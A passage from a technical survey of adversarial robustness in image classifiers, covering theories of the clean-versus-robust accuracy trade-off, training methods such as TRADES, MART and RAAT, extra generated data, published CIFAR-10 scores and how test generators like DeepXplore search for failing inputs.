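The 19% can be derived by counting errors on 100 typical inputs. In five of them, x₁ has the wrong sign. A classifier that is 99% accurate makes at most one mistake, so it must follow the weak features against x₁ in at least four of these five. After the attack, the weak features also contradict x₁ in the 95 inputs where x₁ is correct, and these inputs look just like the original five. The classifier therefore follows the weak features in at least four out of five of them and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. In the remaining five inputs, the attacked weak features agree with the wrong x₁, so the classifier gets these wrong too. If its one mistake before the attack were instead on an input with a correct x₁, the total would be lower.

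A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach a robust accuracy of at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches 95% on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes a linear classifier use only x₁ if η is at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 in the example. Ordinary training gives a linear classifier a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%.

More data cannot remove this loss, because it comes from the distribution itself. But the theorem applies only when the attack budget ε is at least 2η, the whole distance between the two classes' means on a weak feature. With η = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, the attacker could move the average only from 0.03y to 0.02y. A classifier using the average would still be correct about 97.7% of the time, more often than one relying on x₁.

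*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. Its example uses p = 0.9, η = 3 and a single weak feature. If an input of class +1 already has a strong feature of −1, and the attacker moves its weak feature from 3 to −3, the result is a typical member of class −1, so it is reasonable to classify it as −1. The theorem counts this as an error because the original label was +1.

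Some evidence suggests that real classifiers use weak features in this way. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. This supports the proposed mechanism for a linear model on an easy task, but not directly for deep networks on photographs.

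### How far apart the classes lie

If a small change never alters what a picture shows, people can classify the picture correctly before and after the change, so they seem to be both accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, without using human perception as evidence. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 intensity levels. On SVHN it was 0.094, or about 24 levels, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. Changing two images by up to eight levels each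 can close a distance of at most 16 levels, so no two of these training images from different classes can be made identical. Distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger.

If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a simple rule is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. The rule chooses the class closest to the input, measuring the distance to each class as the distance to the nearest image that class could contain. A CIFAR-10 cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 54 levels from every other class. After a change of eight levels, it is at most eight levels from the cat class and at least 46 from the others, so the rule still chooses cat. The distances also change gradually as the input changes, a property called local Lipschitzness, which Yang and colleagues consider essential for robustness.

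The rule needs the distance to every possible cat picture, but a training set contains only a few thousand of them. A new cat may be closer to a known dog than to any known cat, even if no known cat and dog are close together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while they measured only samples. They still conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap and the perturbation budget is large relative to the distance between them.

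That reply does not rule out an inherent loss, because a sample from the artificial task would pass the same separation test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier for that task can exceed 95% robust accuracy. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference between two particular inputs on any feature, whereas the theorem depends on the difference between class means on a single feature.

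If an accurate and robust classifier does exist for photographs, adversarial training's failure to find it still needs an explanation. Yang and colleagues point to poor generalization from training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images but only 83.51% of clean test images, while an ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images.

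Adding dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to improve generalization, raised the adversarially trained network's clean test accuracy to 85.20% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it raised clean test accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05%, but an ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66%, leaving a loss of 3.6 points. Poor generalization cannot account for the whole loss, because dropout had eliminated the gap between the adversarially trained network's training and test accuracy on SVHN.

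### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a task in which accuracy and robustness are compatible but robustness needs far more examples. The points in each class are normally distributed around a centre, which is θ* for one class and −θ* for the other. The vector θ* has d entries and length √d, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to train an accurate linear classifier, whose weights are the example multiplied by its label.

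Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. With weights taken from one example, the classifier's score for a new input of the positive class has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600. The score is almost never negative, so clean accuracy is nearly perfect. But the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower the score by a quarter of that sum, about 10,200, which is more than the average score.

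Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in the weights by a factor of ten. The sum of the weights' absolute values falls to about 10,100, which limits the attacker to lowering the score by about 2,500. The score still averages about 10,000 without an attack, so the classifier now withstands attacks with the same budget.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that about ε²√d examples are enough for a robust accuracy of 99% in this task, as long as ε is at most 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing if it has fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. These formulas describe how the number of examples needed grows with d, but their constants are unspecified, so we can't use them to calculate how many photographs a real network needs.

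The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Similarly, adding a thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

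Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on real images by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching it on clean data. On SVHN, the largest of the three, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results help explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

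### Correct examples that raise the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on altered images can reduce clean accuracy even when all the labels are correct and the model can represent the true rule.

The simplest example is a linear model with three weights. It fits its training data exactly, using the smallest possible sum of squared weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 2), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with the correct target 2. The model learns the weights (0, 0, 2), so its error is 1 in the first weight and 0 in the others.

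Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is then (0.5, 0.5, 2). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong by 0.5.

Whether this helps depends on the inputs the model later receives. If the features are independent with mean zero, the expected squared error is the sum of each weight's squared error multiplied by its feature's variance. If the first two features both have variance 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the second feature's variance is 10 instead, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The extra point determined only the sum of the two weights, and the model's bias toward small weights divided that sum incorrectly.

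Raghunathan and colleagues derive the general condition under which extra training points raise the clean error of linear models of this kind. One part of the change in error always lowers it, and another can raise it, depending on how the inputs vary. Extra points cannot raise the clean error if all features are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if the training data determine every weight. Enough varied data should therefore remove the loss.

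The team also compared adversarial with ordinary training on subsets of CIFAR-10, and the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the number of training images grew. They take this as a sign that the loss could vanish with unlimited data, though it remained even with all of CIFAR-10's training images. The linear analysis also assumes that altered inputs keep their correct labels and that training always yields the solution with the smallest weights. No such simple rule determines which solution a deep network reaches.

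### What happens with more data, larger budgets and larger networks

A further explanation, due to Nakkiran (2019), is that the model is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes his view that robust training is at odds with simplicity and that the loss comes from a set of available classifiers that is not complex enough. The competing explanations lead to different expectations:

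| Cause of the loss | More training data | Larger budget | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features that an attacker can reverse (Tsipras and colleagues) | Loss remains | Loss appears once the attacker can reverse useful features | No improvement |
| Model too simple (Nakkiran) | Loss remains | Loss grows if the robust boundary becomes more complicated | Loss shrinks |
| Too few examples to fix the weights (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Loss eventually disappears | No general prediction | No general prediction |
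| Poor generalization, with classes far apart (Yang and colleagues) | Loss shrinks if generalization improves | No unavoidable loss below half the distance between classes | Depends on how well the network generalizes |

Of the factors that affect clean accuracy, the perturbation budget is the best documented. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell with every increase in the budget from 0 to 8/255. This fits most of the explanations, so it does little to decide between them. The results also show that accuracy can fall even when the classes are not close together in pixel space. A budget of 2/255 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, although half the measured distance between CIFAR-10 classes is 27/255.

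Larger networks seem to lose less clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the narrow network and 7.9 for the wide one. This agrees with Nakkiran's explanation, but a lack of capacity cannot be the only cause. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images, and the robust network that Yang and colleagues trained fitted about 93% of its attacked training images. Yang and colleagues also found almost no loss on MNIST, where a small and a larger network both had clean accuracy above 99%, with and without PGD training.

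Experiments have given opposite results on how the amount of training data affects the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but that this benefit turned into a loss as they added images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank with more images.

More training data can both increase and reduce the loss of clean accuracy in the same task. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove for two simple data models that additional examples can widen the difference in clean error before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) distinguishes weak from strong attackers. According to Raghunathan and colleagues' summary of that work, the loss under a weak attacker first grows and then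 shrinks to nothing, but no amount of data removes the loss under a strong attacker, which can change the true label. An experiment over a limited range of dataset sizes may show only the increase or only the decrease.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also finds a lasting loss of clean accuracy, in a simplified transformer that learns to classify from examples supplied with its input. Outside a special case, the adversarially trained model keeps a fixed amount of extra clean error for any budget above zero, even with unlimited data. The theorem applies to normally distributed classes, so it shows that a permanent loss is possible but does not establish one for photographs.

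The CIFAR-10 evidence therefore suggests that limited data and limited network size each cause part of the loss, but it does not show whether some loss would remain without those limits. A test would have to increase data and network size together and compare robust with ordinary training at each size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) comes closest. It predicts robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. The predictions level off near 90%, and matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the paper equates to about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

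Its small study with human participants also casts doubt on the finite-data explanation's assumption that permitted changes never alter the correct label. About 10% of the images altered by AutoAttack no longer fitted their original labels. On those images, a network that agreed with people would be counted as wrong, and training it to keep the original label could teach it to misclassify similar unaltered images.

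## Changing the loss, the model or the data to reduce that cost

To recover the lost clean accuracy, researchers have changed the training loss, combined a robust network with an ordinary one, and added training images. On CIFAR-10, new losses usually change accuracy by one or two percentage points. Extra images and larger networks have together raised robust accuracy by about twenty points, and clean accuracy has risen too.

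### TRADES and the split of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a network's errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Together they make up the robust error:

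robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the earlier example, a network misclassified 100 of 1,000 clean images, and an attack made it misclassify 350 more. If the attack found every possible error, the natural error was 10%, the boundary error 35% and the robust error 45%.

PGD training lowers a single loss that covers two errors: misclassifying a clean image and letting an attacker change the prediction. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives each error its own term, so that the trainer can weight them separately. The derivation is simplest for two classes. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of a score f(x) give the predicted class. The network misclassifies a clean image x when f(x) · y ≤ 0. An attacker can change the prediction when f(x) · f(x′) ≤ 0 for some permitted image x′, meaning that the two scores have opposite signs or at least one is zero.

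Zhang and colleagues replace the count of each kind of error with a smooth upper bound φ(t), such as log₂(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is at least 1 when t ≤ 0 and never negative. The training objective becomes

minimise the average of [ φ(f(x) · y) + max φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Dividing by a positive λ leaves the sign unchanged, so the second term still limits the boundary error. The paper proves that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution and every classifier. For more than two classes, it extends the formula without a similar proof:

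minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and β, written as 1/λ in the paper, sets the weight of the second term. Implementations usually measure that term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. The total loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6, where the second term accounts for over 90% of it.

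PGD searches for the x′ that maximises the disagreement between the model's predictions for x and x′. It cannot start at x, because the two predictions agree there and the gradient is zero, so TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to x.

Zhang and colleagues show the effect of extreme values of β with an artificial task. The inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, and the correct class alternates from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as β goes to zero and the second as β grows.

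On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) gave these results:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β gained more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost when β was small. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 gained 6.4 points for each point lost, while going from 4 to 5 gained only a third of a point. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

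β lets a trainer choose a point on the trade-off curve, but a better method would improve the whole curve. The original comparison suggested that TRADES did so. With β = 1, a wide network reached 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With β = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. As Rice and colleagues later found, however, most of the advantage in robustness came from stopping training early, which helps plain PGD training just as much.

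### MART and friendly adversarial training

The second term of TRADES does not involve the label, so it is also low when a network gives the same wrong answer before and after an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020) introduced MART, which trains on adversarial examples with their labels and weights the disagreement term by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the clean image. An image with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05 and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.8, so the term mostly affects images that the network classifies poorly.

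Friendly adversarial training (*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, 2020) instead weakens the attack by stopping PGD at the first misclassification or a few steps after it. If the prediction changes at the fourth of ten steps, training uses an example from about that point rather than the one with the highest loss. This keeps training images from moving deep into another class's region and saves computation, but the network trains on fewer of the worst permitted changes.

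### Three recent diagnoses

MART increases the pressure on difficult images, while friendly training reduces it. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that standard adversarial training already pushes too hard on these images. They attacked a PGD-trained ResNet-18 and measured how far its raw scores moved between each clean image and its altered version. The scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. By contrast, in an ordinarily trained network given images with random noise, the scores moved more on the misclassified images.

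Wang and Liu conclude that the network has learned to ignore the perturbation on difficult images, which leaves it with little information for placing the boundary. But there is a simpler explanation: sorting images by whether the attack succeeded could produce the observed pattern even if the network had not overlearned anything. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change in scores to be misclassified, whereas an image far from it can undergo a large change and still be classified correctly.

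Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT) penalises uneven changes in the model's class scores along the path from the clean image to the adversarial one. If the score for "cat" falls from 5 to 3 over the path, it should be 4 at the midpoint. Adding this penalty to PGD training raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 83.20% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. Other results were mixed. Added to MART, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3. On CIFAR-100, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 1.7 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.1.

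In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) experimented on images near the boundary, which they define as correctly classified images that an attack can flip with a tenth of the usual budget. When they cut the training perturbations on these images to that tenth or to zero, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same cut on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. This is stronger evidence than a difference in scores, because they changed the training and observed the effect. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that smaller budgets for low-confidence images help single-step training.

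Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), keeps the reduced budget for boundary images and adds a second penalty. RAAT makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. It then penalizes the model if its prediction on the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions. If those two predictions give "cat" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the prediction on an equal blend should give 0.7.

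The next table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Consistency training, an earlier method, penalises the model when its predictions differ between attacked versions of two such crops or flips.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% |
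| Consistency | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| PGD with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| Consistency with RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |

MART was 2.4 points more accurate than PGD training under a 20-step PGD attack but no better under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was five points lower. TRADES gained 0.9 points of AutoAttack accuracy but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. RPAT and RAAT improved both accuracies over plain PGD training. RAAT's lead over consistency training was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between repeated runs.

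RPAT and RAAT also work with ReBAT, a stronger training procedure that averages weights over time. On a network similar to ResNet-18, ReBAT alone reached 82.09% clean and 50.72% AutoAttack accuracy. RPAT raised these to 82.63% and 51.00% in Wang and Liu's tests, and RAAT raised them to 82.76% and 51.65%. Wang and colleagues list lower figures for RPAT in their comparison, 82.27% and 50.75%, which make RAAT's advantage look larger than it does against Wang and Liu's figures.

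### When gradients conflict

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a third diagnosis in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*. When training mixes a clean loss with an adversarial one, the two losses can pull the weights in different directions. They measure this conflict by multiplying the lengths of the two weight gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Using a linear approximation, they prove that an upper limit on the conflict grows with the square of the perturbation budget. With a fixed mixing weight, opposing gradients can cancel out and stall training.

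Conflict-aware training favours clean accuracy by setting a minimum cosine γ between the update and the clean gradient. If the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients already exceeds γ, it uses only the clean gradient. Otherwise, it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the cosine up to γ. For example, if the clean gradient is (1, 0), the adversarial gradient is (0, 1) and γ is 0.8, the update direction is (1.33, 1).

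The reported gains are very large. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.39% to 86.59%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 47.03% to 74.42%. But the results show signs of gradient masking. When the attack budget was raised from 8/255 to 32/255, the new network's accuracy under PGD fell only to 70.33%. The baseline network still had 38.77% accuracy at that budget, so the PGD attack was probably weak as well.

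The CIFAR-10 table in the published paper has no AutoAttack results. An appendix to the preprint, *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024), reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.17% for the same network, less than half its accuracy under PGD. With γ = 0.9, clean accuracy rose to 90.09% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 24.72%. A small β in TRADES likewise gives higher clean accuracy and much lower robustness.

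The preprint presents results from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, as evidence against masking. The conflict-aware network kept 73.44% accuracy under this attack, but an ordinarily trained network kept 70.30%. Because the attack barely harmed the undefended network, the results can't show that the defence works.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

Instead of training one network to do both jobs, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine two finished networks. One, g, is accurate but easy to fool, and the other, h, is robust. For each class i, the mixture gives the probability

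(1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x)

where α is between 0 and 1. This needs no further training, but every prediction requires running both networks.

An attacker can make g give any wrong class a probability close to 1, so it may seem surprising that the mixture resists attacks at all. The reason is that probabilities limit the damage. In the worst case, g favours a wrong class by 1, which counts for 1 − α in the mixture. If h still favours the correct class by a margin m, this counts for αm. The correct class wins whenever αm is greater than 1 − α, so h needs a margin of more than

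(1 − α) / α

With α = 0.6 the margin must exceed 0.67, and with α = 0.75 it must exceed 0.33. If α is below 0.5, the required margin is above 1, which is impossible, so there is no guarantee. Raw scores have no upper limit, so if they were mixed instead, g's scores could outweigh h's by any amount.

The mixture works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest class probabilities for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The gap averaged 0.768, with a median of 0.933, on attacked images that the network classified correctly, and 0.434 on clean images that it misclassified. The ordinary network's gap averaged 0.982 on clean images that it classified correctly.

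Suppose α is 0.6 and these averages apply. On a clean image that h gets wrong, h's weighted margin for the wrong class is at most 0.6 × 0.434 = 0.26, while g's weighted margin for the correct class is at least 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.39, so the mixture is correct. On an attacked image, h's weighted margin for the correct class is 0.6 × 0.768 = 0.46, and g's weighted margin for a wrong class is at most 0.4, so the mixture is again correct.

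In tests, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on the whole mixture rose from near zero to more than 30% as α passed 0.5. That was about two thirds of the robust network's own accuracy. Further increases in α lowered clean accuracy only slowly.

The mixture's predictions can also be proven robust if h's probabilities change at a known maximum rate. Suppose each probability can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and h's probability for the correct class is 0.9 higher than for any other class. Then h alone is guaranteed to stay correct up to a distance of 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. With α = 0.75, the mixture is guaranteed to stay correct up to (0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25) / (0.75 × 2), or about 0.28. This distance is smaller because part of h's margin must offset the worst possible output from g.

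*MixedNUTS* (2024), a later method from the same research group, makes better use of this difference in confidence. It applies a nonlinear transformation with three adjustable parameters to the networks' raw scores before mixing the probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the paper reports that clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points, while robust accuracy fell by 0.87 points under attacks designed for the mixture. This trade-off is much better than any of the new losses achieved, although the comparison doesn't account for the extra computation the second network requires.

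### Separate normalisation and AdvProp

A network can also treat clean and adversarial images differently during training. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each internal signal over a mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. Adversarial images can shift these statistics. If a signal averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 1, which matches neither group's mean.

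AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shares all the other weights. During training, the network uses the adversarial layers both to generate the adversarial images and to compute the loss on them. At test time, it uses only the clean layers.

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, an ImageNet classifier, by 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, the test set of fog, blur and other corruptions, by 6.5 points. Goodfellow and colleagues had also seen adversarial examples improve clean accuracy on MNIST, but earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had generally reduced it. AdvProp's result suggests that mixing the statistics of clean and adversarial images had caused part of that loss.

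AdvProp uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy and resistance to natural corruption. It is not a defence against PGD, so it does not solve the trade-off for a defender. At test time the network uses its clean normalisation layers, and the adversarial loss never trained the network with those layers. Switching to the adversarial set for attacked images would require knowing which images an attacker had altered.

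### More starting images for PGD

Schmidt and colleagues' theory suggested that robust training needs more examples than ordinary training. TRADES made it easier to use images without labels, because its second term compares two predictions and doesn't need the correct class. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to label 500,000 similar images from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. A robust network trained on the original and newly labelled images together reached 89.69% accuracy on clean images and 59.53% under AutoAttack.

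Pseudo-labels, which are labels assigned by a classifier, are useful even though they are sometimes wrong, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels well over 90% of images correctly, far more than a robust network does under attack.

The extra images, whether they come from the web or from an image generator, enter the training set unperturbed. PGD then perturbs them afresh each time they come up in training, as it does the original photographs. This gives the network more images around which to learn robustness. The generator produces its images without searching for inputs on which the network fails.

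*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced web images with synthetic ones from generative models trained only on the original training set. These included a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. With 100 million generated images, a wide network reached 88.74% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 66.10% under AutoAttack.

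The generator was trained only on the usual 50,000 photographs, so its images add no new information about the world. They may help by filling the gaps between training images, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a perturbation for each training image. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images drawn from a simple random distribution could improve robustness.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model and 50 million generated images. With the same network size, clean accuracy rose to 93.25% and AutoAttack accuracy to 70.69%. These gains came with half as many generated images as before, which suggests that image quality is an important factor.

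### How far scale can go

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) found that earlier record-setting methods had divided computation poorly between network size and training data. With a better balance, the researchers beat the previous best score using 20% less computation for training and 70% less for each prediction. Their largest network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean inputs and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

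The study predicts a plateau near 90% and finds that some attacked images no longer fit their labels, so the room for useful improvement above today's best scores is closer to 15 points than to 25.

Zimmerli and colleagues studied scale outside adversarial training. They tested 36 image classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six groups of altered images, including geometric masks, corruptions and artistic renderings. None of these attacks used the networks' gradients or a norm-based budget. The average share of correct answers that the attacks turned into errors followed the formula

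success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives a success rate of about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, so using 18,000 times as many images lowers the rate by only 13 points. A tenfold increase in network size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. These two drops partly count the same effect, because networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59.

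Data quality and network design also mattered. The attack succeeded 10.3% of the time against DINOv2-G, the most robust classifier. Two SigLIP classifiers were almost as robust, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images. These results agree with the CIFAR-10 evidence that better images can help more than extra ones. They don't show how ordinary networks trained on billions of images would perform against PGD, a far more demanding test.

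### The best published scores

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It is a WideResNet-94-16, the architecture of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, with MeanSparse added. After training, MeanSparse replaces internal signals that are close to their average with that average, which blocks small variations an attacker could exploit.

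The table shows how robust accuracy rose at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The networks differ in size, so not all of the improvement comes from the extra images.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 from the web | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
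| *Better Diffusion Models*, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same architecture with MeanSparse | Generated | 93.60% | 75.28% |

Clean accuracy rose by 8.7 points from the first row to the last, and robust accuracy rose by 22.2. The two measures can therefore improve together, although any single method still involves a trade-off between them. The best network is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier.

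The last step in the table, a gain of 1.6 points, is less certain than the others. MeanSparse makes part of the network flat, so small changes in a signal do not affect the output. Similar flat components made gradient attacks unreliable on several earlier defences. AutoAttack reduces this concern by including a search that uses no gradients, but only an attack designed for MeanSparse could settle whether the gain is real.

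Progress has been slower on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 500 training photographs per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the 2023 method with 50 million generated images reached 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% under AutoAttack.

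## How test generators produce new inputs

Software test generators search for inputs on which a trained network fails, unlike the image generators used to get the best CIFAR-10 scores. Test generators differ in how they search and in how they determine the correct output for each input.

### Seeds, mutations, scores and oracles

A test generator starts from a seed, such as a photograph from the test set. It mutates the seed, for example by brightening it or rotating it slightly, and runs the network on the result. It uses a score to choose which changes to pursue. The generator also needs an oracle, the software-testing term for whatever determines the correct output.

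Failures in ordinary programs are often easy to detect. A crash is a failure whatever the input, and a well-written square-root function raises an error when given a negative number. But a classifier of animal photographs raises no error when given a picture of a car and simply returns the name of an animal, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. The tester therefore has to get the right label from another source.

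Most generators give each new input the label of its seed. If the seed shows a 5 and the mutation is small, they label the new image 5 too and count a prediction of 6 as an error. Reusing the label is fairly safe within the small perturbation limits of FGSM and PGD, but much less safe when a generator redraws the strokes of a digit.

### DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues avoided the need for a label by comparing several networks trained for the same task, a technique called differential testing. DeepXplore starts from a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the image to maximise

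(sum of F_k(x)[c] over every other network k) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network j away from class c while the other networks keep predicting it, and the last term pushes the search toward inputs that activate neuron n.

Suppose three networks each give class c a probability of 0.9, the chosen neuron outputs 0, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. The objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. A change to the input that lowers the probability to 0.8 in two networks and 0.2 in the third, and raises the neuron's output to 2, increases the objective to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.6.

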